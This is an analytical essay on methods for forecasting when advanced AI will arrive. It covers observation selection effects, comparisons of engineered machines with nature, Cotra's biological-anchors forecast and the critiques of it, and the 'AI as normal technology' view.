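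*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Anyone who thinks about the question still lives on a planet where it did evolve, so their existence may be no evidence of how easily it evolves. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If evolution did need that much luck, engineers might need it too.

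The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so the rule favours that hypothesis by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh practically any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of their kind. Every such observer lives where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth does not show whether it evolves easily, and people have to rely on other evidence.

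Some evidence about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required comes from animals outside our own line of descent, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors were lucky. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use. So did crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore probably took no extraordinary luck. The origin of nervous systems may still have been a fluke, as may the step from a crow's abilities to a human's, which no other surviving lineage has taken. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human level.

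The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence required n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, it would appear at least this early on 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the planets where it evolves. If it requires a hundred, that share falls to about two in ten billion, so a long chain of flukes is very unlikely. Our timing is compatible with a single fluke, and one that was improbable enough would make intelligence just as rare. But the model also makes it unlikely that more than one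 hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. They are less hopeful about repeating evolution on a computer. They estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP a second, though the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. Instead of repeating evolution, developers have since trained networks largely on text that people wrote, a resource evolution never had. The existence of human intelligence now matters mainly as proof that the human abilities machines still lack are possible. It does not prove that anything beyond human level is possible, because there is no example in nature.

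### Birds, planes and brains

Some people accept that machines could in principle match the brain but think its complexity and efficiency put this a long way off. Daniel Kokotajlo disputes this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for advanced AI, evolution would still have produced compact, intricate brains. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances. The brain would look the same whether advanced AI was easy or hard to build, so its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

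Kokotajlo uses the aeroplane as a precedent. In the late 1800s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soared without flapping and how they kept their balance. Kokotajlo guessed that the deciding factor was an engine's power relative to its weight. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines and found that the engines matched bird muscle on this measure at around the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Planes needed neither flapping wings nor a bird's energy efficiency. Kokotajlo argues that stronger engines let cruder designs fly, and that larger networks and longer training likewise make it easier to find a working AI design.

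A good engine was not sufficient, though. The American scientist Samuel Langley's engine had almost four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before their first flight. The Wrights knew how to steer and balance theirs. This fits Kokotajlo's view that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, and insight determined who did it first. But the decisive quantity is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand, and flight is only one case. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence, and would like someone to check whether other inventions with a model in nature followed the same course.

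Kokotajlo also explains that a sceptic could repair the argument by showing that advanced AI needs some particular feature of the brain, and that developers will not find it soon after their networks are large enough. His best candidate is the ability to learn from little data. Nobody can practise running a company a million times, so an AI that needs that much practice may never become good at it. He thought this a good argument but was not persuaded. AI models have since learned to write software and prove new theorems, although they train on thousands of times as much text as anyone meets in a lifetime. Those tasks evidently did not require human-like efficiency, though it may still be necessary where data is scarce.

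### Many paths to one goal

Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* argues that a technological goal fails only if every route to it fails, so it is usually a mistake to conclude, as critics often do, that a goal is out of reach because one step in a plan will probably fail. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making material for an atomic bomb. Each had serious problems, but only one had to work. If five independent approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

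The calculation changes if the approaches share a step. If all five also depend on a step with a 30 percent chance of success, the overall chance falls to 20 percent, and adding more approaches cannot raise it above 30 percent. Gwern accepts arguments of this kind, along with arguments from the laws of physics. He compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. Breeding embryos through many generations in a laboratory requires one delicate conversion of cells, which probably has no alternative. Assembling the DNA from scratch can use any of several methods, so he bet on assembly.

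Better chips, better algorithms and better data are partly separate routes to more capable AI. But nearly all current work on them concerns large neural networks, and a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. The argument that AI can advance by many paths is therefore stronger over several decades, when people could develop alternatives, than over the next few years.

Proofs of impossibility need the same scrutiny, because they depend on assumptions that engineers may be able to avoid. In his 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman discussed a theorem that set a limit on the sharpness of electron microscopes. Microscopes had already reached that limit, but the theorem assumed symmetrical lenses with steady fields, and Feynman asked why the fields had to be symmetrical. In the 1990s, physicists got past the limit by using asymmetrical lenses.

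### A destination without a date

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is the most general form of the idea that some route will work. It holds that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a technology only delays it, because general progress in tools and understanding eventually makes it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

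Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. The conjecture also depends on research continuing, which a catastrophe, for instance, could prevent. And people may gain a capability but not keep using it, as when airlines gave up supersonic flight.

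The conjecture also gives no dates. Bostrom points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, we may know that a traveller will have arrived after five hours without knowing where she will be after one.

In 2020 Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on selection effects, used experience curves to estimate how far technology could go, based on how much more people could produce. Output has grown so fast that everything made in history equals only a few years or decades of production at today's rate. A million years at that rate would yield more than 10,000 times the economic output of all history so far, and several hundred thousand times as many AI chips. Intensive use of the sunlight that reaches Earth could raise energy consumption about a thousandfold.

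If output rose in step with energy, the two factors together would multiply cumulative production by ten million, or about 23 doublings. A technology that gets 20 percent cheaper with each doubling would then cost about 1/180 as much as now. If its cost halves each time, as has been roughly true of information technology, it would cost a ten-millionth as much, unless a physical limit stopped the decline first. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, enough for another 31 doublings. Shulman concludes that, if civilisation survives, most technologies would reach physical limits before people ran out of resources to improve them. He also expects technology to match living things in areas where living things are still ahead. Algae, for example, take hours or days to recover the energy that went into growing them, while solar panels take months or years.

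Shulman gives several caveats. Experience curves have done fairly well on past data, but their errors grow the further they are extended, and this extrapolation goes far beyond any data. Learning rates change, especially near physical limits, and the cost of general-purpose computing was already falling more slowly than before. Investors care little about returns in the distant future. Demand may shift to other goods, and a war could destroy technological knowledge.

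Shulman's calculation is also hard to use in AI forecasts because of the timescale involved. At 3 percent growth a year, 23 doublings of production take about 540 years. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from prediction markets and compute-centric models place the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work, in the 2030s. The calculation gives good reason to doubt that technology will stall permanently near its present level, but very little evidence about the 2030s.

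### From possible to built

The rest of Feynman's talk allows a rare test of how long it can take to build something that physics allows. He estimated that all the world's books contained about 10¹⁵ bits of information. At 100 atoms a bit, that information would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 millimetres) wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He said he was describing what the laws of physics allow, not how to do it. DNA had already shown that such density was possible, since it stores information in about 50 atoms a bit.

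IBM's first disk drive, introduced in 1956, held about 30 million bits in a cabinet of roughly two cubic metres. The largest microSD cards now hold 2 terabytes, about 1.76 × 10¹³ bits, in 165 cubic millimetres. Storage density has therefore increased by almost 13 orders of magnitude in nearly 70 years. Feynman's cube would be about 4.6 million times denser still, or 6.7 orders of magnitude, so engineers have covered about two-thirds of the distance from the 1956 drive to the cube on a logarithmic scale.

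*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* makes the same comparison and puts engineers within three orders of magnitude of the estimate, which is too generous. The paper assumes the card's storage element is a cube 0.6 millimetres on each side, but even then the densities differ by a factor of about 6,000, nearly four orders of magnitude. The element must also be much larger than that, because memory chips hold roughly 20 billion bits per square millimetre. At that density, 2 terabytes need nearly 900 square millimetres of chip, which could not fit in such a small cube however thinly manufacturers sliced it.

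Laboratory devices have come much closer than commercial products. In 2016 physicists at Delft University of Technology built a memory that stores each bit in the position of a single missing atom, and used it to store part of Feynman's talk. It held one kilobyte and had to stay at about −196 °C. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that something being physically possible does not prove that engineers can build it. They expect very capable AI to close such gaps quickly, because they regard this kind of engineering as mostly a matter of thinking. The slow progress since 1959 relied on human thinking, so it does not refute their view, but it does not support it either.

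Feynman was much better at judging what was possible than when it would happen. In his 1959 talk, he imagined telling his university's librarian that in ten years her 120,000 volumes would fit on one library card. By his estimate of the information in a book, those volumes contain about 5 × 10¹² bits, and memory cards with that capacity first went on sale in 2019, 60 years after the talk. He also offered two $1,000 prizes and did not expect to wait long for winners. One was for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch wide, and he paid it in less than a year, according to Laser Focus World. The other was for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times, and nobody won it until 1985. Both were physically possible in 1959, but nobody could have predicted from physics alone that the second would take 25 years longer.

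## The view that nature's designs are a yardstick for forecasts

Kokotajlo compared one machine, the aircraft engine, with bird muscle. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared several machines with their natural counterparts and looked for a pattern. Engineers and evolution have worked on many of the same problems, such as pumping blood, collecting sunlight and detecting light. If engineers usually fall short of nature by about the same factor, a forecaster can apply that factor to intelligence too. The forecaster measures what the brain does, then allows for the usual shortfall to estimate how much computing a machine with similar abilities will need. This requires knowing only how far engineers are behind evolution at a given date, not whether they will eventually overtake it.

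### Machines against organs

Christiano's comparison is an informal document of about eight pages. For each machine he asked how much energy or mass it needs to reach a given level of performance, and how much its natural counterpart needs. To compare the cost of making them, he converted the machine's price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. He estimated the cost of an organ from the food energy in its tissue, usually between 1 and 1.5 kilocalories a gram. The results, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), were:

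| Machine | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its cost in energy | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its cost in energy | 2 worse |
| V100 (an AI chip) | FLOP per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
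| Light detector | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

Christiano concluded that human artefacts are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4 orders of magnitude. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent.

The pattern is less consistent than that summary suggests. Six of the rows compare how well the machines run, excluding what they cost to make. The midpoints of their ranges average 1.75 OOMs worse than nature, but they vary from 1 OOM better to 3.5 OOMs worse. Because that spread is 4.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 30,000, the average is a poor guide to any single machine. Solar panels are the clearest exception. They convert about a fifth of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, while most crops store 1 or 2 percent of it at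 best. A steady shortfall couldn't last long on this measure anyway, since nothing can convert more than 100 percent.

Several entries also rest on guesses. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over a week. Christiano assumed that a person's kidneys use about 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5 percent of the body's mass. But kidneys use roughly 8 percent of the body's resting energy, which is more than 6 watts, and this reduces the gap from 2.5 orders of magnitude to about 1.4. For locomotion he gave no calculation, only notes for a future one, such as that a 20-kilogram industrial robot arm lifts 5 kilograms while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20. For light detectors he used a camera sensor from 2003, and discounted the result because the published figures for the eye combine its best performance on several measures, which it cannot achieve at the same time.

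The manufacturing figures are weaker still. At a price of $1 per watt and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a solar panel takes about 4,000 sunny days to repay its cost. The fastest-growing water plants double in half a day, which gives the 4 OOM gap. But most of a panel's price covers things other than energy. Panels return the energy used to make them in about a year, which would put the gap nearer 3 OOMs. Christiano acknowledged that his conversion might overstate evolution's advantage by up to an order of magnitude. For energy storage, his table gives 2 OOMs, but his calculation gives about 3. Equipment that turns electricity into liquefied gas has to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, and he estimated 12 hours for a liver that turns sugar into fat. His method also implied that a leaf captures the energy needed to build it in about a minute, hundreds of times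 faster than any plant grows, and he said he had little confidence in it.

The choice of cases also affects the average. Christiano pointed out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless, so nobody has tried to build one. The liver's chemistry and the intestines are missing from the table for reasons like this, and including them might make engineers look worse. Other omissions, such as signal speed, make nature look better. A copper wire carries a signal about two million times as fast as the long nerves of whales and dinosaurs, a lead of 6 OOMs for engineers.

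### A chip against a brain

The most important comparison for AI is between a computer chip and the brain. The V100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2017. Christiano estimated that it performs 50 trillion FLOP a second on 300 watts, or about 170 billion FLOP per joule. That speed is 40 percent of what Nvidia advertised, which is realistic for how programs use such a chip. He estimated that the brain performs perhaps 1,000 trillion FLOP a second on 20 watts, or 50 trillion FLOP per joule. On these figures the brain is 300 times as efficient, a gap of 2.5 OOMs.

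Christiano thought this overstated the difference by about one order of magnitude. The brain might do only 100 trillion FLOP a second. Its operations are probably no more precise than 8-bit arithmetic, while the V100 was using 16-bit numbers. The V100 also moves more data for each operation than a simulated brain might need. After these adjustments, he estimated the gap at about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

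The same calculation gives a smaller gap for Rubin, Nvidia's chip for 2026. It can do about 4,000 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, on roughly 2,000 watts. At 40 percent of that speed, it does 1,600 trillion a second, or 800 billion per joule. One chip does more computing than Christiano attributed to a whole brain, but it needs about 100 times the power. The brain is still about 60 times as efficient (1.8 OOMs). Christiano's adjustments would reduce this gap to about 0.8 OOMs, or a factor of six.

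Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers, but Christiano had already counted that change for the V100, so counting it again would be wrong.

Chips have improved more slowly than Christiano expected. He used a processor from 2000, which did 500 million FLOP a second on 20 watts, to estimate that energy efficiency rises by one order of magnitude (OOM) every five years. At that rate, it should have risen by 1.8 OOMs between 2017 and 2026, and his adjusted gap of 1.5 OOMs would have closed by about 2025. Measured with 16-bit numbers on both chips, it rose by only 0.7 OOMs. Comparing 16-bit numbers on the old chip with 8-bit numbers on the new one gives a gain of 1.3 OOMs, still short of the trend.

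Uncertainty about the brain matters more than nine years of better chips, which moved the comparison by less than one order of magnitude. A study by Joe Carlsmith, summarised in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), concluded that the brain probably does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, a range of four orders of magnitude. Depending on where in that range the brain falls, Rubin is anywhere from slightly more efficient than the brain to about 6,000 times less efficient.

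### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used Christiano's comparison in the best-known forecast of this type, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The forecast estimated when someone would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI (TAI). The research organisation Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the forecast, described TAI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

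Cotra started from a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain, then asked whether a machine with similar abilities would need more or less. It might need less because human designers could do better than blind evolution, or more because many of nature's designs are still beyond them. Cotra considered examples of evolved and designed systems, and compared AI programs with animals whose brains did a similar amount of computing. A program that played the video game StarCraft seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. Cotra settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude, so the machine would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.

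Training such a machine takes far more computing than running it. Cotra estimated the amount by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

The middle quantity, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience a model needs before training can measure whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but when learning to run a company, it might take years to find out whether a decision was good. The number of data points grows with the size of the model. For a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, Alexander puts the total training compute at about 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon length. A horizon of nine hours, or about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, would then require 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

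Cotra considered three ranges of horizon length and three other ways of using nature as a guide. Each of these six "biological anchors" received a weight, and Epoch AI gives these middle estimates:

| Anchor | Quantity taken from nature | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computation per second | 10³² | 65% for the three neural network anchors |
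| Neural network, medium horizon | The same | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | The brain's computation per second and the size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all of these estimates were much too low.

Christiano's comparison also affected the lifetime anchor. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra likened running a brain to running a machine, and a childhood's learning to manufacturing one. Cotra reported that Christiano had found human artefacts to be about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than nature in energy use and 3 to 5 worse in manufacturing. Cotra therefore thought training deserved a larger penalty than running.

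There were other reasons for a penalty. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and the StarCraft program on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to learn. Cotra raised the lifetime estimate by about 3 OOMs, a figure the report calls somewhat arbitrary. Cotra then ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already used without producing transformative AI, which raised the middle estimate to 10²⁸.

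For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second over 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra thought engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste, which was a reason to lower this figure, but left it unchanged, partly because it might understate how much computation evolution had done.

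Finally, Cotra estimated when anyone could pay for these amounts. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, all within certain caps. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median date to 2050.

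Together, these growth rates add about 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Cotra calculated that each order of magnitude of model size adds about two orders of magnitude to training compute, because a larger model also needs more data. The penalty of one order of magnitude from the comparison with nature therefore delayed the neural network anchors by about five years. A penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the middle of Christiano's range for efficiency, would have delayed them by about 13 years.

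### Whether nature is a fair guide

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the amount of computing evolution or a brain used is almost no guide to how much researchers will need, because researchers search for designs very differently from evolution and can use insight, which evolution lacks. He also expected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find new ones long before then. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will do so once people can build them as large as the Moon.

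One reply is that evolution can still provide an upper limit, even if researchers take a different route. If evolution produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, researchers who found nothing better could in principle copy the process, so they should not need more. But nobody knows how much detail the copy would require. Simulating only the nervous systems might leave out something essential, such as the bodies and surroundings that made intelligence useful. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described also weakens the limit, because evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, in which case a second run might not produce intelligence.

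The routes also partly overlap. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of real neurons, and some AI researchers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience. An engineer who copies a design can end up near it despite starting elsewhere. This makes the brain more relevant to AI than the Moon is to spaceships, but it does not show whether a machine would need ten times the brain's computation, a thousandth of it, or a thousand times as much.

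Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the forecast did not make, including some about how people would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he interpreted the forecast as a way to bound timelines and contrasted it with a climate model, which tries to combine every major influence on temperature into a best estimate. Cotra's forecast leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to gather suitable training data. Karnofsky agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way the calculation assumes, through one enormous training run in which a model learns the hardest tasks by trial and error.

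He thought the forecast could still show which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's figures, developers could afford training runs by 2060 that were about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent for 2036.

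Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against this use of the anchors than against a precise date. If researchers find a more efficient route than evolution did, transformative AI arrives early, which is compatible with an upper limit on the computing required. But that limit implies a latest date only if computing is the main obstacle, and it gives no reason to rule out early dates. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at no more than 50 percent because he judged that too many uncertain things would have to go right within 15 years.

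A commenter on the forum LessWrong criticized the idea of a steady shortfall. The commenter found it very strange that the gap between natural and artificial designs should be about the same in unrelated fields, and thought the evidence thin. The commenter also wanted a clear rule for choosing measures, since the gap obviously isn't constant on all of them. For example, the commenter didn't see why a forecaster should compare the size of a brain with the size of a network and not the computing that went into training each. Other requests were for more cases, more careful estimates, and the same comparison repeated for 1950 or 2000. If the gap is similar in every field at any given time, all fields should improve at a similar rate.

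Christiano's own historical figures suggest that if the gaps between human technologies and nature's designs were similar around 2018, they were much less similar in 2000. He found no camera sensor from 2003 to 2008 that clearly beat the 2003 one, while by his estimate chips were becoming ten times as efficient every five years. The gap between chips and brains was 3 or 4 orders of magnitude wider in 2000 than in 2017, whereas dialysis had been reasonably economical since the 1960s.

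The commenter suggested that the idea might hold if evolution and engineering are both far from the best possible design and have both been optimizing for the same measure. Their results might then depend mostly on how much searching each has done, whatever the field. This would explain why solar panels don't fit, because plants did not evolve mainly to convert as much sunlight as possible, and because the efficiency of panels is already a sizeable fraction of its maximum. It would also limit the method to measures that both evolution and engineering have optimized for and that still have much room for improvement. Intelligence may be one, but a forecaster would have to argue for that.

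### How the forecast fared

The forecast correctly assumed that AI would improve mainly through more computing, at a time when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and it came close on how fast spending would grow. But in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had also moved to an earlier median date for transformative AI, from around 2050 to 2040, by the time of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). There, Cotra recalled having originally given it about a 15 percent chance by 2036.

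Most of the error came from underestimating the growth of effective compute. Alexander reports that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The biggest difference was in algorithms, where Cotra's figure was equivalent to about 30 percent improvement a year and later estimates were about 200 percent.

Cotra relied mainly on one study, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for the forecast, reasoning that progress on a broad task would be harder. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the gains. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast that had received the least attention.

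In a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the forecast by about ten years. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor required 3 × 10³⁴, a difference of 11.5 OOMs. At 3.6-fold growth a year (0.56 OOMs), closing that gap takes about 21 years, until 2041. Cotra's middle date was later because the forecast assumed slower growth in spending after 2025. At 10.7-fold growth a year (1.03 OOMs), it takes about 11 years, until 2031. The forecaster John Crox got a similar date, 2030, in a fuller recalculation that Alexander cites, which put recent figures into a later version of the model.

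Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so nobody knows how much computing it takes or whether the anchors were correct. Effective compute has passed only the smallest anchor, the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP, which it reached in about 2025 at the actual rate of growth. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, which is some evidence that 10²⁸ was too low, though such a change would take time to show.

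Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. But task length is not the same as effective horizon length. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, which has a very short horizon, and the models can then do much longer tasks. The anchor would fail only if models trained on about 10³² FLOP of effective compute were not transformative. At the same growth rate, training runs would reach that level in about 2029.

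Alexander points out that the strangest anchors made little difference to the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that this is no reassurance. Rough estimates work when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, for example, the product is typically off by a factor of about five. But on this view, a method that seriously considers the computing done by nematodes is no longer guided by how intelligence might come about, so its more sensible-looking estimates are suspect too.

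That is too harsh on the evolution anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 10 percent and never presented as the most likely case. The width of the input ranges is a more serious problem. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers 4 orders of magnitude, and Cotra's horizon lengths, from one second to 10⁹ seconds, cover another 9. Averaging cannot make such inputs precise. They produced a fairly narrow range of dates only because exponential growth covers each order of magnitude in a year or two.

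Yudkowsky came closer on the date, since he expected AI earlier than Cotra did. It is harder to settle whether he was right about the reason. Alexander sees no new paradigm since 2020. But around 2024 developers began to gain a lot by letting models do more computing before they answer, and *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this as the sort of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander considers it too small to explain an error in a forecast that covers 12 orders of magnitude. Cotra came closer on the method, because most of the progress has come from neural networks trained on ever more computing, as she assumed.

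Some readers of the review doubted that a single number was to blame. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Alexander's article, one reader suspected that social pressure had shaped the result. This reader thought that with a different figure for algorithms, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander answered that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so Cotra had little choice. The critic noted that Cotra's 2022 update included about five other changes that brought the date forward. Neither side can prove its case, but a forecast with this many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date in the century.

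Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, objected to the comparison with nature itself, and Alexander passed on the objection in *Open Thread 422* (2026). According to Schneider-Joseph, Cotra had judged machines to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, from cases such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100. He argued that most of these cases had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

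The objection is a good one, although Cotra's final penalty for model size was 1 OOM, not 2.5. Cotra treats the penalty as a fact about the algorithms of 2020 and assumes that algorithms improve from there. Suppose someone had used the same method and penalty in 2000. At Cotra's rate of improvement, they would have expected better algorithms to cut the computing needed for training by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 by 2020. But anyone who repeated the comparison in 2020 would have started again from the original figure, so the two forecasts for the same machine would differ by 2 or 3 OOMs. Cotra's comparison of AI programs with animals avoids this problem because it depends on how good the programs are, but it relies on judgements such as how impressive a honeybee is.

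## The view that tasks, experiments and institutions set the limit

Some researchers expect AI to become much more capable but think its effects will depend mostly on how predictable the world is, how long experiments take, and how quickly organisations change the way they work. If they are right, comparing a chip with a brain is of little help to a forecaster, because the machine is mostly not what limits progress.

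### Tasks with little room above human skill

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out much of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which greatly changed the world but took decades to do so. One of their arguments is that few real tasks are like chess, which machines play far better than people because it rewards fast calculation. In many other tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from chance, and greater intelligence does not remove this "irreducible error". They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

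A common way of scoring forecasts shows how little room there might be. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning, a perfect forecaster still has an average error of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent has an average error of 0.22. A perfect forecast would reduce that person's error by less than 5 percent.

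But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen good private polls might correctly put the chance at 90 percent, which lowers the irreducible error to 0.09. An AI that gathered or combined more information than a team of people could therefore have a lower error than the team's limit. A small gain in accuracy can also be worth a lot. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when the candidate wins, a forecaster who knows the real chance is 70 percent makes an average return of 17 percent.

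Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in most tests of AI persuasion, the people being persuaded have little at stake. In some tests from one study of dangerous AI capabilities, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others involved a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Because the stakes are so low, such tests are poor evidence either way about whether AI could talk someone into serious self-harm or crime.

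*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. That may be hard to settle, because Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting. The reply also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Most of their case doesn't depend on irreducible error anyway.

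### How long organisations take to change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each happen at their own pace. Their main precedent is electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to have a visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

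Learning from the real world can be slow too. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and so collect better data. This took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and each round could be only somewhat larger than the last. Much of a company's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

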